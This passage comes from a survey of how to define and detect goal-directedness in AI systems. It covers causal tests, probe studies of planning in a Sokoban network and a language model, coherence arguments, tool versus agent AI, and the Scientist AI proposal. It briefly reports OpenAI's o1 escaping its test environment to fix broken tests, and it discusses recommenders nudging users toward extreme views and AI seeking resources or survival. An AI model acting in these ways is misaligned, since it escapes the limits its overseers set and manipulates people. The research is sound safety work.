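Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which agent each belongs to. They prove that the algorithm is correct if every agent always makes the best available choice and certain other conditions hold, but these conditions can fail in practice. For example, if a robot and a human want the same thing, the algorithm counts them as one agent.

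The thermostat fails this test because it does not adapt when someone rewires it to a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained on rewards the same way, because the finished policy does not adapt to a changed environment unless it is retrained.

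Language models complicate this account. Their weights stay fixed after training, but a user can describe a change in the prompt. If a model reads that two buttons have swapped functions and then presses the other button, it has adapted without retraining.

### Disagreements with behavioural scores

Suppose a second mouse always goes right out of habit. While the cheese is usually on the right, both mice go right every time, and MEG gives each the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. If the cheese then moves to the left for good, the first mouse learns to go left and the second doesn't. MEG still gives both mice 0.69 because it scores consistently avoiding the cheese the same as consistently seeking it, but on the ratio that Everitt and colleagues use, the second mouse's score falls from 1 to −1. An observer can therefore detect the habit with a behavioural score, but only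 by measuring the score before and after the change. The observer can use the causal definition to work out which situations to compare.

In other cases, the behavioural measure counts a system as an agent when the causal test does not. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's move-proposing network as an agent, but the causal test would exclude the trained network because it would still propose moves that surround more territory if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

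The test can also uncover influence that designers meant to exclude. A recommendation system may earn more clicks by nudging users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often fit such models to records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people started to react differently, the records would change, then the user model, and then the recommendations, so the system would still be adapting to how it influences people.

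### Recovery from disturbance

Flint's definition also involves changing something and watching what happens, in this case the system's current state. One example in *The ground of optimization* is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

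The recovery has limits. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 100 makes each step overshoot further than the last. A system's *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which it still reaches its target, and Flint expects every basin to have a boundary.

The definition applies to a whole system, such as a team of builders together with their bricks. If someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. The definition doesn't require a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. This suits trees well, but Kenton and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent.

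Flint distinguishes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from a robot that carries a ball there. A barrier on the slope stops the rolling ball, but a good robot lifts its ball over it. The robot is also *retargetable*, meaning that changing a few bits in its memory can give it a new destination. No tiny change to the ball would do this. Retargetability is probably the closest of Flint's ideas to the ordinary notion of having a goal, because a small part of the system determines where the whole system ends up.

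The definition is hard to apply to systems that don't approach their target gradually. For example, a program that finds a minimum algebraically in a single step has no intermediate guess to disturb.

### Internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can interpret a machine's internal physical states as beliefs, so that the machine updates those beliefs correctly and always takes the best action given them.

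Suppose a mouse's brain contains a counter that starts at zero. It goes up by one whenever the mouse smells cheese on the left and down by one whenever it smells cheese on the right. The mouse heads left if the counter is positive and right if it is negative. If sniffs are correct 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds by four in favour of the side the mouse smelled. An observer can therefore read a counter at k as odds of 4^k to 1 that the cheese is on the left, which is a belief of 80% at +1 and 94% at +2.

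In general, let ψ(m) be the belief that the observer assigns to internal state m, and let π* be the best policy for the goal the observer has in mind. The definition requires that

ψ(next state) = the belief that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m), after the new input

action(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo confirm that such machines exist by constructing one from E. J. Sondik's 1978 solution to a decision problem with two hidden states. The machine's internal state is a single number, which an observer can read as the probability of one of the hidden states.

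The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. A mouse that searches an empty grid for cheese can meet both conditions, even though its MEG for the goal of getting cheese is zero. In that case, an internal definition detects something the behavioural score misses. But to apply the definition, the observer has to know exactly how the machine works. The definition also excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, which probably includes most animals and neural networks.

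A system's internal structure can also fit more than one interpretation. The mouse with the counter might believe that its nose is wrong 80% of the time and want to *avoid* the cheese. It would then take a positive counter to mean that the cheese is probably on the right, and go left. This interpretation also meets both conditions. It is the cheese-hating mouse from Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, except that the oddity is in its beliefs instead of its planning.

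The construction that made a brick a perfect optimiser still works here. Take any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. An observer can interpret it as believing in an outside world that always mirrors its own state, and as wanting only to do whatever it does in each state. Under that interpretation, it updates its beliefs perfectly and always acts optimally. A useful definition therefore has to restrict the beliefs an observer may attribute as well as the goals. Biehl and Virgo partly accept this, since they define an agent as a system together with a particular interpretation of it.

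### Prediction when the goal is known

Observers often lack access to a system's internals, so it matters how well they can predict the system from its behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies a favourable case, in which an observer watches an AI system in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in a new one. The observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, and the system always does what it believes is best. Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

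In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Would the AI still prescribe B if every patient also took a drug that gave them good blood pressure?

The evidence seems to favour B, but it covers only the two in five patients who already have good blood pressure. A works for half of them and B for all. Nobody has seen how the other three in five would respond to either treatment once the drug had taken effect. The AI may have either of two models of the world that agree on everything the observer has seen.

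| Patients | A works for | B works for | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Bellot and colleagues prove that, after a change of this kind, an observer can rule out an action only if some other action does better in the worst case the data allow than the first does in its best case. With the second drug, B could work for 40% to 100% of patients and A for 20% to 80%, so the observer can't rule out either. Prediction is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

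Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system's behaviour does not determine its goal. In the medical example, the observer knows the goal but still can't predict how the AI would respond to a change, because the observer doesn't know the AI's beliefs. In the causal test, researchers avoid this difficulty by making the change and watching the response. But they can't try every change in advance, and the changes that matter most for safety may be too dangerous to try.

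### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can also try to read a network's beliefs and plans from its activations. Some of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards and had no built-in model of it to plan with. They used *probes*, small models trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations.

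Using probes, the researchers found plans forming inside the network, and altering these plans changed its behaviour. The plans emerged during training together with an ability to benefit from extra computation. The planning method resembles a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

This is stronger evidence than the look-ahead in the chess network, which often found a winning move and then overrode it. It brings the Sokoban player close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, but that definition also requires an objective represented inside the network, and finding a plan there does not reveal the objective it serves.

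### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests to study GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid, with its own position marked A and the goal marked G. It chose one step at a time and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

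On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes.

The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. This is evidence that performance didn't depend on crude habits, such as a preference for moving right.

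Objects that looked like goals did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

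Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association would explain the detours at least as well as a second goal of collecting keys. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys open doors even when there was no door.

#### What the probes found

One set of probes predicted the contents of every square from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. On grids 11 squares wide, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Its predicted positions for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it was much worse at locating walls.

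Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. The earlier activations worked better for sequences of five or more moves, but with them the probe still got only 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely right. Random guessing would get 0.1%, though that is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often repeat the same move.

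Reasoning also reduced the accuracy of the map probe from 75% to 60%. The researchers interpret this as the model shifting its attention from the layout of the grid to its next step. The model may also still represent the layout, but in a form or at a point in the text that the probes did not cover.

The researchers used the maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map, which suggests that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but an inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by chance, and the researchers do not estimate how often. Overall, the real grid predicted about 87% of the model's moves, while the decoded map predicted 82.5%. The map did better when the researchers allowed several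 possible positions for the model and the goal, but a move then had to be right for only one of them to count.

To test whether this information drives the model's choices, the researchers copied in activations from a grid with a different start or goal. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer, did change it. But copying every layer at the grid text is close to showing the model the other grid, and doing so just before the answer is close to copying in a decision the model has already made. The maps therefore lack the causal evidence that Bush and colleagues have for the Sokoban plans.

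#### Maps and goals

The probes reveal more about the information the model represents than about its goals. The "goal" on the decoded map is just the square marked G, and a model avoiding G would also need to represent its location. The plan probe predicts what the model will do but doesn't show why. The main evidence that the model pursues the goal is still its behaviour. It usually heads for G wherever the researchers put it, and it reliably fetches a key when it needs one. This goal also came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether training gave the model goals of its own.

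*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that store goal information from those that only appear to have goals. In the maze, a test might look for activations that represent the instruction to reach G, then alter them so that the model avoids G while its map stays the same.

### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

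In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer must make certain choices, which they call a *reference frame*, before any measurement can show whether a system is an agent. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal.

Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice. When a person explores a room with a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having 20° as its goal, so the observer needs a rule about which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs but always the same output for the same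 input, so one observer may call it adaptive and another may not. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

Kenton and colleagues concede that what their own definition counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what thermometer someone builds, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead.

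The other definitions also depend on choices that someone has to make. Biehl and Virgo take the machine's boundary as given and let the observer choose the interpretation. Flint's definition needs no boundary between agent and world, but someone still has to decide which disturbances to consider and how small the set of target states must be. Researchers who use probes have to decide what to look for.

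But Abel and colleagues' further claim that these choices are arbitrary does not follow, because some frames suit a given question better than others. For example, a thermostat's designers belong in a model that predicts what the manufacturer will sell next year, but not in one that predicts what the thermostat will do tonight if someone swaps the heater for a cooler. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could guide the choice of frame.

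The choice of what to count as part of an AI system can hide a risk. A recommendation system with fixed weights may not adapt when its users start to react differently. But if its developers retrain it every week on new clicks, the system and its retraining together do adapt, and a test of any single version would miss this.

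## Arguments that a capable AI must have goals

Three arguments suggest that any very capable AI system must have goals. The first starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause, the second from the advantages of acting without supervision, and the third from the knowledge of the world that skilled behaviour requires.

### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro proposed an early version of this argument in 2007. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave a well-known defence of its first half. The full argument has three premises:

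1. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, someone can offer it a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Very capable agents will not let this happen, so they will act as if they maximised expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility seeks particular outcomes in the world.

#### Exploiting inconsistent preferences

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that seems to prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and that pays a penny for each swap. If it starts with an apple and 100 pence, after three swaps it has an apple and 97 pence.

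| | Fruit | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 100p |
| After the first swap | Banana | 99p |
| After the second swap | Carrot | 98p |
| After the third swap | Apple | 97p |

The agent has its apple back and is 3 pence poorer. A trader could repeat the cycle 33 times and leave with 99 pence.

No utility function fits these choices if utility depends only on the fruit and the money. If u is the value of each fruit in pence, the three swaps require

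u(banana) ≥ u(apple) + 1, u(carrot) ≥ u(banana) + 1, u(apple) ≥ u(carrot) + 1,

and adding these together gives 0 ≥ 3.

Expected utility theory demands more than the absence of cycles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or values them equally.
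- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability.
- **Continuity.** Nothing is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of something better.

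The argument needs a separate way to exploit violations of each condition, because this theorem is not about exploitation. Bales finds no way to exploit violations of continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This is odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything. The lack of such an exploit may not matter much, since one could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

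Completeness is more contested. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent this, because the album's utility would have to equal both the egg's utility and the higher utility of the egg plus a dollar.

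A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg, and then the egg for the album plus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but together they cost it a dollar. Thornley suggests that an agent which has turned down an option should never later choose anything worse than that option. An agent that has given up the egg then keeps the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, this rule protects it from every exploit of this type without making it act against a preference or requiring it to maximise expected utility.

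The difficulty may also affect the other conditions, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's exploitation arguments for them assume completeness. Thornley also reviewed the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite and found that none shows an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk exploitation. One of them, the complete class theorem, does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

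A critic replied in the comments with a theorem. If an agent has a price for swapping any situation for any other, and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of swaps that ends where it began, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted this but answered that ruling out cycles is far from enough to show that an agent maximizes expected utility. The critic had also acknowledged that having a price for every swap already assumes complete preferences. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

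Bales suspects that the argument from exploitation supports completeness if the aim is only to model an agent's behaviour. Thornley's own rule makes this plausible, because once an agent following it has swapped the egg for the album, it acts just as if it valued the album at least as much as the egg.

#### Would capable agents avoid exploitation?

Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, competition removes the weaker ones, and being easy to exploit is a form of incompetence. Bales accepts that this puts some pressure on AI systems to be consistent, but doubts it would remove every inconsistency.

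Companies, for instance, face fierce competition, yet their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but by two votes to one the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle like the one in the fruit example. Companies presumably keep voting because nobody exploits these cycles in practice, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

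Exploiting an AI system in this way would require someone who knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the right goods to trade. A dishonest trader has easier methods, such as lying, which also work on perfectly consistent agents. Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could put into improving, say, its financial reasoning, and maximising expected utility exactly takes an infeasible amount of computation if the agent's model of the world is detailed.

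An AI system with cyclic preferences might not benefit from building a consistent successor. The fruit trader's successor would have to give up one of the three preferences. If it preferred carrots to apples, it would pay to swap an apple for a carrot, which is worse by the original system's standards.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but argues that a system much more intelligent than humans might still look consistent to them because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. This is a fair point, but it only supports a claim about how the system would look to people, not about whether all its preferences are consistent. Bales similarly concludes only that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a real danger.

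#### Does maximising utility mean seeking outcomes?

Shah (2018) argues against the last premise in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Any policy maximises some utility function, including those of the brick and the twitching creature in the earlier examples, so a perfectly consistent agent need not seek anything in the ordinary sense.

The fruit trader's preferences can be interpreted as consistent in the same way. Bales notes that it might value a banana most at the first step, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. Each penny would then have bought the item it valued most at that step.

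This creates a dilemma for the coherence argument. If utility can depend on the whole history of events, no series of trades can prove that an agent was exploited. If utility depends only on outcomes, the fruit trader is wasting its money, but making that restriction assumes what the argument was meant to show, that the agent cares about outcomes.

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a hospital administrator, Robert, who could spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three lives, or $1 million on a liver transplant that will save one. If Robert pays for the transplant and rejects the machine, reversing the decision would save two more lives and leave him with $900,000 more. To save as many lives as possible, he has to trade money for lives at a consistent price. The argument assumes that Robert wants to save lives, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that logic alone does not prove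 he must.

A defender could reply that training provides the missing premise. If developers grade a system on its results, training will penalise circular trades that leave it worse off, so a tendency to make them is unlikely to survive. This is a good reason to expect systems trained in that way to seek outcomes, but it depends on the training method, and the theorems about consistency add little. Shah's post distinguishes the claim that intelligence implies goals from the claim that people are likely to build systems with goals, and disputes only the first.

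AI Impacts takes an intermediate position, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directedness but don't logically require it. This is plausible for a system that already has some goals, because inconsistent choices make it worse at achieving them. It therefore has a reason to correct itself, which a system with no goals would lack.

Specific predictions about an AI system therefore require assumptions about which utility functions it is likely to have. Bales gives the example of a system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on the number of games or on where and when they are played. Such a system would plausibly try to survive and gather resources, whereas a system that gains utility from its own twitches might do neither.

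### The performance argument

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI developers could avoid many dangers by building *tool AI*. Such an AI works out which actions would best achieve a given result and shows them to a person, who decides what to do. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which finds a route for the user to drive.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against relying on tool AIs. Gwern claims that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools, and that people will therefore turn their tools into agents.

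Agents are useful because they work faster and cost less than systems that need a person to approve and carry out every action. How much this matters depends on the task. In financial trading, the opportunity may be gone before a person has read the recommendation, but a week's delay hardly matters to someone designing a bridge.

One argument that intelligence requires goals is that learning and thinking involve choices, such as which data to study, which calculation to run next and which experiment to try. A system that makes these choices well should outperform one that accepts whatever it receives. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,024 positions, and it works up to some unknown position and fails above it. A learner that chooses its own tests can halve the range each time and find the last working position in 10 tests, while one that receives results from random positions will need about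 1,500 on average.

But halving the range is a fixed rule that fits in a few lines of code. To choose tests well, the learner needs a measure of what each test would reveal, but no further preference about how the world turns out. It is harder to keep the learner free of such preferences when its tests affect the world. A system that chooses its own experiments in a real laboratory might gain from more equipment, money or cooperative staff, and seeking these is the kind of instrumental subgoal that worries safety researchers.

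The size of the advantage also varies. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text that people had already written, so a passive learner can become quite capable when others have done the exploring.

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed another alternative to the general agent, which he called *comprehensive AI services*. He describes many specialised systems, each of which does a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit, while other services do the research that improves them. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent can, without any one system pursuing long-range goals across all areas. Drexler can accept most of what Gwern says about the value of choosing data and computations, because a service can make such choices within its own task. The two disagree more over work that is hard to divide. Running a company, for example, involves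 thousands of small decisions that depend on each other, and a single agent may handle it better than a collection of services.

Drexler does not predict a world without agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his disclaimer that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

*Tools want to become agents* gives an example in which a user asks a tool AI for the best plan they can carry out with their resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The AI can recommend this without wanting anything, and the user can ask for plans that don't use the AI. But the example shows that a human decision-maker offers little protection if they simply follow the AI's advice.

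Gwern's argument supports the prediction that people will make capable systems into agents because agents are worth more, but it does not show that a capable system *must* be an agent. The prediction looks good so far. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

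Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger claim that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The incident is evidence that training can produce initiative that nobody requested. However, OpenAI trained o1 with rewards for solving problems, so the incident provides little evidence about an equally capable system trained only to predict.

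If capability required goals, the only way to avoid powerful goal-directed systems would be to avoid powerful systems. If capable systems will have goals only because commercial pressure leads developers to build them that way, laws or agreements between developers could in principle counteract that pressure.

### The world-model argument

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because the world is its own best model. If knowledge and goals are this closely connected, it might seem that a system that understands the world well must have goals too.

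The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent always sees the current state. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the agent always takes the same action for the same goal and history.

A goal is either a list of subgoals to complete in order, such as reaching a door and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such lists. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, or at least 90% of it if δ is 0.1.

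By a *world model*, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. They show how to calculate such an estimate from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose δ is 0.1 for the mouse on ice, whose steps succeed with probability 0.75. If the mouse can handle goals of depth 11, the error is at most 0.20. The bound falls to 0.06 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

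The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an experimenter tells the mouse to press one of two levers and then try the same step 100 times. If it presses the left lever, it reaches its goal when at most k of the steps succeed, and if it presses the right lever, it reaches its goal when more than k succeed. The mouse can't control how often it slips, so its choice of lever reveals which result is more likely. A perfect mouse presses the right lever when k is below 75 and the left lever when k is 75 or more, from which the experimenter can infer that about 75% of steps succeed.

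The theorem assumes that the agent is competent but assumes nothing about its preferences, so it doesn't depend on the coherence argument. It also allows some ignorance. An agent can do well without knowing about very rare events, and one that pursues only immediate results may need no model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not the exact probability.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world's state or choose partly at random, and to agents that can reach far fewer goals. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because a mouse that chose its lever by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

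Richens and colleagues show that an agent contains a world model in the weak sense that an observer can work one out from the agent's choices. The agent need not have a separate part that makes predictions. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use "world model" for many different things, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

#### Why a model does not contain an agent

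The theorem shows that an agent that reaches goals has a model of the world. An argument that capable AI must have goals would need the converse, that a good enough model of the world contains an agent, and this doesn't follow from the theorem. Even the agents in the theorem need no goals of their own, since they pursue whatever goal someone gives them.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two better-known procedures. In planning, one derives a policy from a model and a goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, one tries to infer the goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure derives the model from a policy and a goal. Each procedure needs two of the three, so a model alone does not determine a goal or a policy. For example, if a weather model predicts that seeding the clouds will bring rain, a farmer who wants rain may seed them, while a festival organiser who wants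 to avoid it may leave them alone.

Training a predictor might still give it goals as a side effect, but those goals would come from the training, not from the predictor's accuracy.

#### From predictor to agent

Although a predictor need not be an agent, it is easy to turn one into an agent. If a predictor can estimate the chance of an outcome for each possible action, this short loop does the rest:

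    repeat:
        for each possible action:
            ask the predictor how likely the goal is if that action is taken
        carry out the action with the highest probability

With this loop, the mouse on ice goes right as long as the cheese is usually on the right. If the programmer changes "highest" to "lowest", the mouse avoids the cheese, even though the predictor is the same. If the cheese moves and the predictor learns this, the mouse changes direction. The predictor and the loop together therefore pass the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, although the goal appears only in the loop.

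The loop has two practical limits. First, it requires predictions of what an action would *cause*, and a predictor trained on past records may only capture what usually accompanies the action. If doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, for example, the records may link the drug to death even though it saves lives. Second, the loop compares only single actions, and checking every longer plan soon becomes impossible. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion plans of twenty steps.

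With language models, programmers usually avoid this search by writing a *scaffold*, which is code that repeatedly asks the model to suggest a sensible next step, carries it out, and reports the result back to the model. Anyone with access to a predictor without goals and modest programming skill could make it part of an agent this way, so its developer also has to control who can use it and how.

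## Predictors designed to have no goals: the Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely things are without preferring any particular outcome. Its designers want it to be highly intelligent, so their success would show that a very capable system can lack goals.

The idea grew out of work on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. In early research on oracles, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and others looked for ways to contain a superintelligent system that might already have its own goals. Containment is difficult because answers influence the people who read them. For example, an oracle with the goal of making accurate predictions in the long run might give answers that make the world more predictable.

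Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed training an oracle without ever giving it goals. Bengio then launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's researchers have since described the design in more detail. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains it without mathematics. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

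### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and act accordingly. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, so removing any one should remove much of the danger. The Scientist AI would have a lot of intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

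They define a goal as a broken symmetry, meaning that a goal-directed system prefers one outcome in its environment to another when everything else is equal. A chess engine playing White prefers a White win to a Black win, and a programmer could just as easily build one with the opposite preference.

Their simplest example is a classifier that gives one class double weight. Suppose a spam filter outputs a probability q that an email is spam, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the true probability is p, the filter gets the lowest average penalty by answering q = p. Now suppose the programmer doubles the penalty on spam emails. The filter then has to minimise

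−2p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and the best answer is q = 2p / (1 + p). For an email that is equally likely to be spam or not, the ordinary filter answers 50% and the double-weighted one answers 67%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the second filter has a preference and the first does not.

Both filters may well score zero on MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. MEG is zero for any outcome a system can't affect, and an answer doesn't change whether an email is spam. If the answers determine which folder each email goes into, both filters can score above zero for the contents of the folders. The symmetry definition is stricter because it tests for bias in the answers themselves, rather than influence on the world. This is useful for safety, since a biased answer may start to matter as soon as somebody acts on it.

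But the definition also depends on a choice of baseline. Doubling the penalty for errors on spam has the same effect as training on a collection in which every spam email appears twice. An observer could therefore say that the double-weighted filter has no preference, only a mistaken belief that spam is more common than it is. The filter's bias counts as a preference relative to one prior and as a belief relative to another, much as the cheese-hating mouse's behaviour fitted several combinations of goal and planner. This is why the Scientist AI's safety argument requires a neutral prior.

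### How the system would work

People write with purposes, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how they persuade, flatter and deceive. It may also repeat false claims because they are common. The designers' remedy is *contextualisation*, which means rewriting the training data so that each item records something that really happened. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth".

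Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. This works even for contested moral claims and for "Hello!", which is neither true nor false. The safety case lists the requirements for this step, called contextualisation, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

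The system treats the claim itself, "X is true", as a hidden variable that may help explain why somebody said X. Suppose a seller writes that a food supplement works, and a clinical trial reports that it doesn't. In this invented example, the seller would make the claim with probability 95% whether or not the supplement worked, and trials reach the right verdict 90% of the time. If the supplement was equally likely to work or not before either report, then

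P(it works | both reports) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The seller's claim cancels out of the calculation, so repeating it a thousand times would not change the result. A model that imitates text might output that the supplement works, because most of the text about it comes from the seller.

The *predictor*, written Q, makes such judgements about any statement y in any context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

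P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where P₀ is the prior and D_n is the contextualised dataset of n records. The prior favours simple causal explanations, and in the 2025 proposal it weights theories by length in the same way as Orseau and colleagues weight descriptions. The training objective J(Q) measures how far the predictor is from the posterior, and is zero only when the two agree on every question.

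Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor *honest*, meaning that its answers depend only on the evidence and the prior, not on any outcome it is trying to bring about. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. It keeps no memory between questions, so it is less able to pursue a plan across many of them.

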